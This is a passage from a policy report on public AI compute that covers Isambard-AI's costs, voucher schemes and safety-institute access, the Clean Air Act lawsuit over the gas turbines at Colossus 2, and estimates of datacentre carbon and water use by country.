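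Isambard-AI has to stay busy to cost less than renting. Spread over four years, its £225 million comes to about £10,300 per GPU a year. If power and staff add about £5,000 to that, as in the Colossus 1 estimate, and a pound buys $1.35, each GPU-hour costs about $2.40 with the chips always busy. The machine is then cheaper than renting at $3 per GPU-hour only if its chips are busy at least 79% of the time. With a six-year life, the break-even falls to about 61%.

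Oversubscribed calls for applications suggest that Isambard-AI is busy, but they are evidence of demand rather than use. A project can win 100,000 hours and leave many unused because its software fails or its staff are away. UKRI sets usage quotas over each project's life, which should reduce this. Published monthly utilisation figures would be the best evidence of how busy the machine is.

### Dependence on donors

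A broker of computing time doesn't have to buy machines, but it can't guarantee that their owners will keep lending them. The NAIRR pilot, for example, offered time on Summit, a supercomputer that a US government laboratory retired in November 2024, less than a year after the pilot began. Corporate donors can also leave when their pledges end, and they have more reason to do so when paying customers want the same chips. Rental prices have risen this year, so each donated hour now costs donors more in lost revenue.

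Donors also influence what researchers learn to use. A student who spends two years on one company's cloud may well choose it again as a paying customer. The donation is still useful, since the student might otherwise have had no compute, but this influence is a reason for a broker to have several donors and to pay for some capacity itself. NAIRR's federal machines partly protect it from relying on donors.

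### Subsidies that suppliers keep

Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers may simply subsidise incumbent companies. Suppose a cloud company rents out all its chips at $2 an hour, and the state then offers to pay 40% of the bill. If supply can't grow quickly and the company raises its price to $3, the state pays $1.20 and the user $1.80. The user saves 20 cents an hour, and the company keeps the remaining dollar of the subsidy.

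India required suppliers to match the lowest accepted bid for each type of chip, which guarded against them capturing the subsidy through high prices. If users paying ₹65 an hour received the full 40% discount, the average price before subsidy was about ₹108, or $1.20. OpenAI's average cost in 2025 was about $2 per H100e-hour. The comparison is rough because India's fleet includes slower, cheaper chips, but it gives no sign that suppliers overcharged. The greater risk now may be that suppliers with low agreed prices prefer to rent their chips to other customers.

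Britain is also trying vouchers. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered around 20 small companies up to £400,000 each in credits from approved cloud providers, with a ballot if too many applied. At $3 an hour, each award would buy up to 180,000 H100-hours. The pilot commits the government to no more than about £8 million and leaves it with no machines to replace, but also with no computing capacity once the credits run out.

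### The case for public compute

Davies and Vipra argue that access to large-scale compute helps determine who can take part in AI development, and therefore what gets built. Governments have long paid for scientific computers that the market would not have supplied, for uses such as weather forecasting and climate research. A public machine can also support AI applications that few companies expect to profit from, such as a Cornish language model.

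Their argument draws on documents, two expert roundtables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. This evidence is more useful for understanding how the schemes work than for judging how much good they have done. They also see a conflict between two aims that governments like to combine. A state that wants to win an AI race has reason to concentrate its compute on a few promising companies, while one that wants a wider range of public-interest work should spread it out. They found that most schemes mainly serve researchers and do less for other public-interest users.

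They therefore attach conditions to their support. They say governments should keep industry lobbyists away from compute strategy, consider obligations for users, supply skills and other resources along with the chips, plan funding over the long term, and demand environmental commitments. Governments should also tackle market concentration in other ways, because buying chips alone can entrench the companies that already dominate.

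Britain does well on several of these. Its £2 billion commitment to public compute runs until 2030, Bristol's staff help start-ups adapt their software, and Isambard-AI runs on renewable electricity with a PUE of about 1.06. Britain does less to impose obligations on users. The minister Baroness Lloyd (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that users must sign agreements to obey the law, including copyright law. But reviewers in the open access call score projects on their fit with the priority areas, ambition, need for the machine and approach to ethics, and a company gains no marks simply for releasing its model to the public.

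Limiting industry's influence looks even harder. AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia are all formal partners in AIRR. A government needs its suppliers' help to run a complex machine, but it could keep them out of decisions about what to buy next.

### Does the money end up with Nvidia?

Critics of public compute object that it takes money from taxpayers and gives it to the company that already sells most AI chips. In Britain they have a point, since Nvidia's chips provide almost four-fifths of AIRR's H100e. It isn't clear how much of Isambard-AI's £225 million reached Nvidia, because the total also paid for HPE's servers and other equipment.

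Buying from several vendors is a partial answer. Zenith uses AMD chips, and the extra work for researchers seems modest. According to Cambridge's guide, code written for Nvidia chips in PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework, generally runs unchanged. Some problems remain, including a standard launch tool that currently fails on jobs that need more than one server. The cost also looks reasonable. The government paid £36 million for the Cambridge upgrade, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). If that covered the whole machine, each H100e cost about £25,000, compared with £41,000 for Isambard-AI, although AMD's chips are newer and Bristol needed a new datacentre.

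Britain plans to go further with its next machine. *Expression of Interest* (2026), from the science and technology department (DSIT), sets out a budget of £750 million. This includes £150 million for a promise to buy new types of chip designed for inference, £250 million for other specialised hardware, and £350 million for established vendors' chips, the datacentre and related infrastructure. At least 53% of the money would therefore go to hardware other than established vendors' chips. A guaranteed order could help a young chip company more than a grant, because other buyers would see its product at work.

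The plan's first phase should open in early 2028 and its second in 2029–30, and by then a specialised chip could be a poor match for the latest models. The new suppliers may also turn out to be American, so a wider range of vendors would not necessarily bring national control.

The objection is weaker given who benefits from the finished machine. Nvidia is paid once, and researchers then use the chips for years without charge. A university that rented time from a cloud company would also be paying for Nvidia's chips, plus the cloud company's profit. Public compute doesn't end Nvidia's dominance of the market, but neither do the alternatives available to most researchers.

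### What safety institutes have gained

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an early claim on Isambard-AI. A workshop presentation hosted by STFC (2024), a public research council, listed the institute under its former name, the AI Safety Institute, among the bodies sharing the machine's time. The institute has since given some of its access to outside researchers. A team that includes the non-profit Geodesic Research writes in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) that its work "was made possible only by" this support.

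The team's statement is good evidence that free access mattered, but it doesn't show that the work needed a publicly owned machine, because a grant of the same value could have paid for rented H100s. The researchers also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and judge results, so even with a national supercomputer, the safety project depended partly on gifts from companies whose products such research may criticise.

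Because AIRR is publicly owned, UKRI and the responsible department can pause other users' work to make room for urgent national needs, a power that an ordinary rental contract may not give them. If a dangerous open-weight model appeared, the institute could in principle get thousands of chips within days without bidding against companies. It could also test the model without revealing its testing methods to a cloud company that might have invested in an AI developer. A government could write similar terms into a lease, as the EU has done with some of its gigafactory powers, but it would have to pay a supplier to hold the capacity ready.

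Neither advantage helps much with unreleased frontier models, which stay on their developers' machines. To examine those, an institute needs the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access, however many chips it owns. The evidence from Britain suggests that public machines have given safety researchers compute they couldn't otherwise afford and given officials an emergency reserve, but that the same kind of computing could have been rented.

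## The gas turbines at Colossus 2: who answers for the pollution

Isambard-AI runs on renewable electricity, but Colossus 2, the Memphis datacentre where SpaceX trains Grok, ran on gas for most of its first year. It began operating in January 2026, but the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned utility, connected it to the grid only around the end of November, according to Skidmore (2026) in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*. Until then, SpaceX relied on gas turbines that its AI company, xAI, had installed about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

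Generating its own power let xAI start sooner. One of its vice-presidents told Mississippi's environmental agency about the plan on 25 July 2025. The agency replied four days later, and the first three turbines were on site by 1 August. These dates come from the *Complaint* (2026) that began a lawsuit over the plant by the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation. The turbines were quick to install because they arrived on trailers. A conventional power station would have taken far longer, since the wait for some large gas turbines is more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

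The grid connection won't end the use of gas. Elon Musk says it will add almost a gigawatt, a figure the TVA has not confirmed. But SpaceX also wants to expand Colossus 2 from about 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts and plans a permanent 1.2-gigawatt gas plant in Southaven.

### The earlier dispute at Colossus 1

xAI had already taken this approach at Colossus 1, less than ten miles away. By 2025 it had up to 35 turbines there and no air permit. Officials said an exemption allowed turbines to run for up to 364 days, according to an Associated Press report quoted in NewsOne's *NAACP Says It Will Sue Elon Musk's AI Company*. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, replied that no such exemption existed and that the 364 days had passed anyway. xAI maintained that it was obeying the law.

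On 2 July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The company removed the other 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The NAACP and a local group also appealed the permit, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025).

PC Press' *xAI dobio dozvole za 15 generatora prirodnog gasa* lists the permit's yearly limits, which include 87 tons of nitrogen oxides and 9.8 tons of formaldehyde (in short tons, about 907 kilograms each). Under federal law, a plant that can emit 10 tons of formaldehyde a year is a major source of hazardous air pollution and faces stricter rules, so the permit kept Colossus 1 just below that level. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have helped produce a smaller plant with enforceable limits, but a month later xAI was installing turbines in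 another state.

### From three turbines to 69

Published counts for Southaven differ mainly because the company kept adding turbines.

| Date | Turbines | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | Emails from the company's consultant to the state |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | Aerial photographs |
| 7 April 2026 | At least 27 | Satellite photographs |
| 6 May 2026 | 33 | The NAACP's request for an injunction |
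| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| July 2026 | 59 | Press report |
| 31 July 2026 | 69 | Agreement to remove them |

The first three turbine counts come from the NAACP's complaint. The next three come from Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The turbines on site may not all be running. On 31 October 2025, for example, thermal images showed at least nine of the 18 in operation.

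SpaceX has agreed with Mississippi to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, 2026). The company expected the removal to take a year. The state lets each temporary turbine run for up to 12 months, but it has given some of them five more months because the permanent plant is late (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026).

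Some reports also give a figure of 41 turbines, which is the number the state has approved for the permanent plant. Environmental groups appealed that permit in April. The state's permit board upheld it after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

### The claim that the turbines are mobile

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. In areas that meet the federal standard for a pollutant, anyone building a plant able to emit 250 tons or more of it a year needs a permit first. To get one, the owner must show by computer modelling that the plant won't push local air beyond federal limits, and must install the best available pollution controls. The public can comment before the state decides. Each state carries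 out these rules through a plan that can be enforced in federal court once the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves it.

Mississippi's environmental agency decided in July 2025 that its plan didn't require permits for the turbines, because they would be "temporary" and stay on flatbed trailers. xAI also argued in court that they were "mobile sources", a category the plan exempts.

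The NAACP replied that the plan has no exemption for temporary plants and that mobile sources are things like cars, trains and aircraft. Federal standards treat a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle for transport. The plaintiffs also say the turbines stand on concrete pads among transformers and gas lines and weigh 200,000 pounds each, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026).

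The NAACP has the better argument, because a plant's effect on its neighbours doesn't depend on whether its turbines are on wheels. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the EPA had rejected the mobile-source reading in January. But xAI can fairly say that it asked the state first and got a written answer, which could matter if the court sets a penalty.

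### The government's attempt to end the case

On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that enforcing federal law is the executive's job, so private citizens can't seek penalties payable to the US Treasury if the government objects. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin joined the motion in July.

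The department also argued that the suit threatened national security. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) quotes a declaration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley described Grok's use in strikes during the conflict with Iran and warned that limits on power or reserve computing capacity could impair military use.

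This is hard to reconcile with how SpaceX uses its capacity. A month before the motion, it had leased about 105,000 of the GPUs at Colossus 2 to Anthropic. If power ran short, SpaceX might have been able to protect Grok by buying back some of that capacity. Stanley's evidence shows that the military values Grok, but not that the military needs every turbine in Southaven.

Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the case on 19 October but refused to dismiss it. She reasoned that Congress let citizens sue when regulators decline to act, and that government enforcement blocks such a suit only if federal or state officials bring their own case and pursue it diligently. Neither had done so, and she considered the national-security argument irrelevant to that question. Four days later the government filed a new claim asking her to declare that it could end the suit.

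On 30 October she also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, that the NAACP is entitled to sue, and that citizen suits of this kind are constitutional. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would have a legal case, so she rejected xAI's main legal defence without finding that xAI broke the law.

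| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Are the turbines exempt as mobile sources? | No, under the ruling of 30 October |
| Can the federal government end the suit? | No, under the ruling of 19 October |
| Did xAI or MZX Tech violate the Clean Air Act? | Undecided |
| How much have the turbines emitted? | Disputed estimates, no finding |
| Must the turbines stop while the case continues? | No injunction reported |

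The NAACP asked for an injunction on 6 May, and Brown had not ruled on it when she issued her October decisions. The government first tried to appeal in September, before Brown had issued a written ruling, and she called the attempt premature. The appeals court refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). A party normally has to wait until a case ends to appeal a refusal to dismiss it, so the government has now asked the district court for permission to appeal early, Setty (2026) reports in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

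The answer matters beyond Southaven because nearly every major federal environmental law lets citizens sue, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* points out. If the government wins, an administration could excuse any company it favours from such a law just by objecting when the company's neighbours sue.

### What the turbines emit

Nitrogen oxides form when burning fuel heats air enough for its nitrogen and oxygen to combine. They irritate the airways, and in sunlight they react with other gases to produce ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Ozone can trigger asthma attacks. Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. Researchers have linked them to heart attacks and early death in people with heart or lung disease. Formaldehyde is a gas that irritates the eyes and throat and can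 cause cancer.

Pollution controls can cut much of a gas turbine's nitrogen oxide emissions. Water injection cools the flame so that fewer nitrogen oxides form. Selective catalytic reduction goes further by passing the exhaust and a chemical such as ammonia over a catalyst, which turns most of the remaining nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. According to the complaint, only the 14 smallest of the 27 turbines had catalytic reduction. The other 13 provided 313 of the plant's 495 megawatts, nearly two-thirds of its capacity.

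The plaintiffs have published several estimates of what the plant could emit in a year:

| Estimate | Nitrogen oxides (tons) | Fine particles (tons) | Formaldehyde (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, 27 turbines | 1,700 | 180 | 19 |
| May 2026, 33 turbines | 2,508 | Not given here | Not given here |
| October 2026, expanded plant | More than 5,000 | More than 400 | More than 47 |

The extra turbines explain most of the increase. The April estimate is about 63 tons of nitrogen oxides per turbine, and the May estimate is 76. If the October estimate covers all 69 turbines, it is about 72 tons each. These estimates of potential emissions assume that the turbines run almost constantly, and idle turbines emit less. But whether a plant legally needs a permit depends on its potential emissions, and even the lowest total estimate is nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold.

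Colossus 1's permit shows what stronger controls can achieve. It allows 87 tons of nitrogen oxides from 247 megawatts, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. The April estimate for Southaven is 3.4 tons per megawatt, about ten times as much.

There are few independent measurements of the turbines' pollution. When the city of Memphis tested the air near Colossus 1 in June 2025, its contractor didn't measure ozone, and according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, the wind was blowing the turbines' exhaust away from the two nearest test sites. The results therefore can't show that the air was safe. Monitors around Memphis and Southaven have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years. That problem began before the turbines arrived, but it left residents with less margin for added pollution.

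The best evidence so far is a satellite estimate of nitrogen oxide emissions from the Southaven plant. Researchers using a NASA air-quality satellite estimated that since February 2026 these emissions have averaged about 19 times the level the state permit anticipates, according to Myers in *Study*, a summary of a local newspaper's report. That permit is presumably the one for the permanent plant, since the temporary turbines never had one. If so, the comparison shows how much dirtier the temporary plant is than the one the state approved, not that SpaceX exceeded a limit on the temporary plant. Satellite estimates also require separating a plant's exhaust from that of nearby traffic and industry, and they don't measure what residents breathe at street level, which monitors upwind and downwind of the turbines could do.

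### How the same carbon moves between reports

Gas turbines also emit carbon dioxide, which warms the climate wherever it is released. Companies usually report greenhouse gases under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard that divides emissions into three categories. Scope 1 covers emissions from fuel a company burns in its own operations. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its supply chain, including services it rents and assets it leases to others.

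Many companies count a site's emissions as their own if they have operational control, meaning the power to set how the site runs. Leasing a datacentre can therefore move its emissions from one company's scope 1 or 2 to another's, even though the site burns the same fuel.

Take a 300-megawatt site that runs constantly, with 200 megawatts from the grid and 100 from gas turbines beside it. Assume that the grid emits 0.35 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and the turbines 0.55. In a year the site emits

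grid: 200 × 8,760 × 0.35 = 613,000 tonnes

gas: 100 × 8,760 × 0.55 = 482,000 tonnes

or 1,095,000 tonnes in total. The owner and a tenant could report these tonnes in several ways:

| Arrangement | Owner's report (tonnes) | Tenant's report (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner runs the site for its own AI | Scope 1: 482,000; scope 2: 613,000 | No tenant |
| Tenant rents computing, and owner controls the whole site | Scope 1: 482,000; scope 2: 613,000 | Scope 3: 1,095,000 |
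| Tenant controls the datacentre, and owner controls the turbines | Scope 1: 482,000; scope 3: 613,000 | Scope 2: 1,095,000 |
| Tenant controls both | Scope 3: 1,095,000 | Scope 1: 482,000; scope 2: 613,000 |

In the last three rows, both companies report all 1,095,000 tonnes. The standard is designed to produce this overlap because each company can do something about the emissions, but adding the two reports together counts them twice. Emissions can also be left out, because many companies' best-known climate targets cover only scopes 1 and 2. The tenant in the second row could therefore use energy that produces a million tonnes of emissions and still announce that it had met its target.

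Colossus 1, which also has about 300 megawatts, could fit the second or third row, depending on how much control its lease gives Anthropic. If a separate power company owned and ran the turbines, the owner in the first row would report all 1,095,000 tonnes in scope 2 and none in scope 1.

Companies can also report a "market-based" scope 2 figure, which reflects their contracts for renewable power. A tenant in the third row could use such contracts to report zero emissions for the grid portion. A company can't use them to reduce the emissions it reports from fuel it burns itself, which gives it a reason to have someone else own the turbines.

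None of these reports would be of much use to the plant's neighbours, because greenhouse-gas accounts leave out nitrogen oxides, fine particles and formaldehyde. The example's turbines could emit about 340 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at the rate in the NAACP's April estimate, or about 35 tons at the rate in Colossus 1's permit, and the carbon total would be roughly the same in both cases.

### One company to sue, and one to decide

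SpaceX's control of both the datacentre and its power plant made it easier for the NAACP to identify whom to sue. MZX Tech owns the land and the turbines, xAI owns MZX Tech, and SpaceX owns xAI. The vice-president who wrote to the state on xAI's behalf was also authorised to sign for MZX Tech, so the NAACP could argue that both companies operated the plant. In the Porto example, the fund, the landlord, the cloud company and the research agency might each say that the turbines were someone else's responsibility. The Clean Air Act limits this tactic by placing duties on both owners and operators, but establishing which company did what could still take years.

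The same control let SpaceX act quickly and on its own. It chose to burn gas before the grid was ready, put the plant about half a mile from homes, and more than doubled the number of turbines after the NAACP sued. A datacentre that depended on a utility for all its power would have had to wait to be connected, and regulators could have used that time to set conditions.

A fine alone is unlikely to change such decisions. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting from 1 August 2025 to 1 December 2026 could cost about $61 million. At the average price in Anthropic's original lease, the 105,000 GPUs it rents at Colossus 2 would bring SpaceX about $13 million a day, so less than five days' rent would cover the fine. Several violations would multiply the penalty, but an order to stop the turbines would hurt SpaceX far more.

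SpaceX also benefited from government support. Mississippi accepted the claimed exemption, and Governor Tate Reeves warned that a forced shutdown would disrupt the state's economy. In November, state regulators set out penalties for starting construction in Southaven without water permits, and the company had told investors these could reach $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). But neither the state nor the EPA brought a case over air pollution, so residents needed an organisation with lawyers and members living nearby. One member, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines, wears earplugs to sleep.

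### What a tenant could promise

Anthropic is not a defendant, and there is no obvious reason it should be. The permit duties apply to those who build, own or operate a source of pollution, and a customer that only uses the electricity normally does none of these. That could change if the customer took over the turbines or decided when they ran.

The tenant's share of the power demand may still be large. If each of its 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 uses twice as much power as an H100, together they need about 260 megawatts, more than half the capacity of the 27 turbines in the complaint. So a tenant with no legal duty can be one of the main reasons for a plant's size.

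A tenant could accept some responsibility through its lease. It could require the landlord to:

- hold every air permit before a turbine starts, without relying on a disputed exemption
- fit catalytic reduction to all the turbines
- publish hourly fuel use and emissions, and pay for monitors in the neighbourhood
- reduce the tenant's computing, at no penalty to either side, on days when ozone is high.

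The last of these would suit a tenant that mainly answers customers' requests, because the tenant can send some of those requests to other datacentres for a few hours. A training run is harder to move but can often be paused.

The terms would need a remedy, such as letting the tenant withhold part of the rent for as long as the turbines lacked a permit. If Anthropic held back 10% of the rent for its GPUs at Colossus 2, SpaceX would lose about $1.3 million a day, more than ten times the maximum fine for a single violation. But a tenant desperate for compute might not insist on such a clause, and residents couldn't enforce it unless the contract gave them that right. SpaceX's summary of the lease for investors mentions no environmental terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic asked for any.

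## The same cluster in different countries: carbon and water

Most datacentres, unlike Colossus 2 in its first year, take their electricity from the public grid. Their carbon emissions therefore depend mainly on which power stations supply the grid, and that mix differs enormously between countries.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's datacentres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of global demand in 2025. In April, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projected about 950 TWh for 2030, including about 465 TWh for AI-focused datacentres. Electricity use at AI-focused datacentres rose by 50% in 2025 and is projected to triple by 2030, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Tripling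 to 465 TWh implies that they used about 155 TWh in 2025, roughly a third of the datacentre total. In November, the agency raised its 2030 projection for all datacentres to 1,000 TWh and attributed about three-quarters of the growth to AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

The sources of this electricity vary by region. According to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, the IEA expects that in 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the power for American AI datacentres and coal about half for Chinese ones, while renewables will supply nearly 70% of datacentre electricity in the European Union. The agency expects datacentre emissions to rise by 70% while electricity use doubles, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about 15%.

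### A model cluster of 1,024 GPUs

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, by Muntaser Syed and four co-authors, estimates what the same small cluster would emit in different countries. The cluster has 128 Nvidia servers, each with eight H100s and a peak demand of 10.2 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.80, the whole site uses

128 × 10.2 × 1.80 × 8,760 = 20.59 million kilowatt-hours a year.

Multiplying this by a grid's carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per kilowatt-hour, gives the cluster's yearly emissions. On Bangladesh's grid, which gets almost 98% of its power from fossil fuels, the result is

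20.59 million × 0.696 kg = about 14,330 tonnes.

The table also shows the results for a more efficient site with a PUE of 1.20.

| Location | Grid intensity (grams per kWh) | Tonnes a year, PUE 1.80 | Tonnes a year, PUE 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 696 | 14,330 | 9,554 |
| India | 670 | 13,795 | 9,197 |
| United Arab Emirates | 468 | 9,624 | 6,416 |
| Kenya | 95 | 1,964 | 1,309 |
| Oregon, United States | 80 | 1,647 | 1,098 |
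| Sweden | 20 | 412 | 274 |

At the same PUE, the cluster emits about 35 times as much carbon in Bangladesh as in Sweden. Syed and colleagues give no source for the Swedish figure of 20 grams, but doubling it would still leave Sweden well below Kenya.

If each tonne of carbon dioxide did $100 of damage, running the cluster in Bangladesh rather than Sweden would do about $1.4 million more damage a year. The cluster itself would cost about $17 million a year, at the $16,650 a year per GPU estimated for Colossus 1. The extra damage would thus add about 8% to the cost. A government that wants compute at home might reasonably accept that for protection against being cut off, but the extra emissions are harder to justify for less essential work.

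### Cooling with water or with electricity

Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which evaporative cooling removes by evaporating water. Each litre that evaporates carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so cooling one kilowatt-hour of computing takes about 1.5 litres. The system uses more in practice because operators must flush out some water before minerals build up. Syed and colleagues assume 1.8 to 3.0 litres per kilowatt-hour, depending on the climate.

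The cluster's computing equipment uses 11.4 million kilowatt-hours a year. Evaporative cooling in the UAE consumes 3.0 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, or 34.3 million litres a year.

| Location and cooling | Implied WUE (litres per kWh) | Million litres a year |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, evaporative | 3.0 | 34.3 |
| Bangladesh, evaporative | 2.8 | 32.0 |
| India, evaporative | 2.0 | 22.9 |
| Kenya, evaporative | 1.2 | 13.7 |
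| UAE, immersion | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The paper's water-use figure for Kenya is below its own range for evaporative cooling. A cool highland site might justify the lower figure, but at 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour the cluster would use 20.6 million litres, about 50% more.

The paper compares the UAE total with the needs of 940 people for a year, at 100 litres each per day. The same water would supply 343,000 people for one day. People in the UAE use more than 500 litres a day, so the cluster consumes about as much as 190 of them. That is too little to be a national problem, but larger sites use more. If all 200 megawatts in Stargate UAE's first phase powered computing equipment with evaporative cooling, the site would consume about 5.3 billion litres a year, as much as 29,000 residents.

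Immersion cooling places servers in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity and pumps the warm liquid to a heat exchanger. If outdoor air can cool the liquid, the site needs almost no water, and the paper estimates a water saving of 98.3%. When the air in Abu Dhabi reaches 50°C, the liquid must be even hotter, or the site must run chillers, which use electricity. The model leaves out this trade-off because it assumes a PUE of 1.80 for every cooling method.

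The UAE gets 42% of its drinking water from desalination, which also needs energy. Syed and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which more computing requires more cooling water, which requires more desalination and causes more emissions. The loop exists but is probably weak. A modern reverse-osmosis plant, which pushes seawater through a membrane, uses roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 litres. Desalinating all 34.3 million litres would therefore take about 137,000 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of the cluster's electricity. Older plants that boil seawater can use several times as much energy.

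Avoiding water could increase emissions. If a dry cooling system raised the PUE by 0.1, it would use another 1.14 million kilowatt-hours a year, more than eight times the electricity needed for desalination. In the UAE this would add about 535 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A well-designed immersion system might lower the PUE and save both water and power, so a buyer should ask for water and power figures at the site's summer temperatures.

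Power stations can consume water too, because many use it to cool their steam. If those supplying the cluster consumed one litre of fresh water per kilowatt-hour, they would add 20.6 million litres a year however the operator cooled the servers. Switching to immersion would then cut the combined total from 54.9 million to 21.2 million litres, a saving of 61%, compared with 98% for the servers' cooling water alone. Gulf power stations cooled with seawater would add much less fresh water. Low-carbon electricity doesn't always save water, because solar panels and wind turbines need almost none but hydroelectric reservoirs lose some through evaporation.

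Water shortages are local, so the same water use matters more in some places than in others. The UAE scores 4.82 out of 5 on the World Resources Institute's index of water stress and Bangladesh scores 1.38, although the cluster uses nearly the same amount of water in both. Bangladesh has other water problems, including floods and arsenic in its groundwater. In India, Syed and colleagues suggest the Tamil Nadu and Gujarat coasts, where wind and solar power could cut the grid's carbon intensity by about a third. But Chennai, on the Tamil Nadu coast, scores 4.5 for water stress in their assessment, so a site chosen to reduce carbon emissions may be in an area short of water.

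### How well the model holds up

Syed and colleagues say their ranking of countries holds across the range of PUEs they consider, which is true if every country has the same PUE. The ranking can change if PUEs differ. An efficient site in Bangladesh, with a PUE of 1.20, would emit 9,554 tonnes, slightly less than the 9,624 tonnes from a UAE site at 1.80. The IEA reports PUEs of 1.1–1.2 at the best hyperscale datacentres and 1.5–1.7 at older or company-run ones, so 1.80 is pessimistic for the Swedish case, which is meant to represent work sent to a hyperscaler.

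The model also assumes that each server draws its maximum of 10.2 kilowatts all year, so the resulting energy figure is closer to an upper bound for the servers. The paper calls it a conservative lower bound because memory operations use so much power, but the 10.2 kilowatts already includes memory. The average can't be higher, and the IEA reports that the load on AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half their rated capacity. The figure does leave out separate storage and networking equipment.

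A more serious weakness is the use of average grid emissions. The average measures how clean a country's electricity is overall, but a new datacentre's effect depends on marginal emissions, those from the power stations that produce the extra electricity. If Kenya met the new demand with an oil-fired plant emitting 700 grams per kilowatt-hour, the cluster would cause about 14,400 tonnes a year, slightly more than the estimate for Bangladesh. If the cluster's operator paid for a new geothermal plant that no one would otherwise have built, the cluster might cause almost none. For the same reason, building beside an existing wind farm on the Indian coast doesn't guarantee the lower figure, since the wind farm's other customers may have to get their power elsewhere.

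A cluster's carbon emissions also vary by the hour. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) reviews research showing that annual "net zero" claims can hide substantial emissions when renewable power is scarce. Delaying work until the grid is cleaner can reduce these emissions, but studies in the review found that long jobs, response-time requirements and limited spare capacity kept the savings well below the theoretical maximum.

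The model also omits emissions from manufacturing the servers, which occur before they reach the host country. Much of the energy is used in the factories that make their processors and memory. If making each server caused 5 tonnes of emissions and each lasted four years, manufacturing would add 160 tonnes a year for the whole cluster. That is about 1% of the cluster's electricity emissions in Bangladesh, 8% in Kenya and 39% in Sweden. The 5 tonnes is only an illustration, but buying fewer servers and keeping them longer matters more where the grid is cleaner.

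### Half-used machines

Idle servers still use electricity. Suppose each draws 30% of its peak power when idle. A cluster that is busy half the time would then use 65% as much electricity as one that is always busy, but do only half the work. Per unit of work, its electricity emissions would be 30% higher and its manufacturing emissions twice as high.

Even so, the choice of country can matter more than either utilisation or PUE. Compare an always-busy cluster in Bangladesh that has a PUE of 1.20 with half-used clusters in Kenya at 1.80. Kenya would need two clusters to do the same work:

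Bangladesh: 14,330 × 1.20 / 1.80 = about 9,550 tonnes

Kenya: 1,964 × 0.65 × 2 = about 2,550 tonnes.

Bangladesh would still emit 3.7 times as much as Kenya, compared with 7.3 times in the original model. Adding the assumed manufacturing emissions, which are twice as high for Kenya because it needs two clusters, reduces the ratio to 3.4. Kenya would still emit less after these corrections, but might not under a different assumption about marginal emissions.

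### Do shared clouds need fewer machines?

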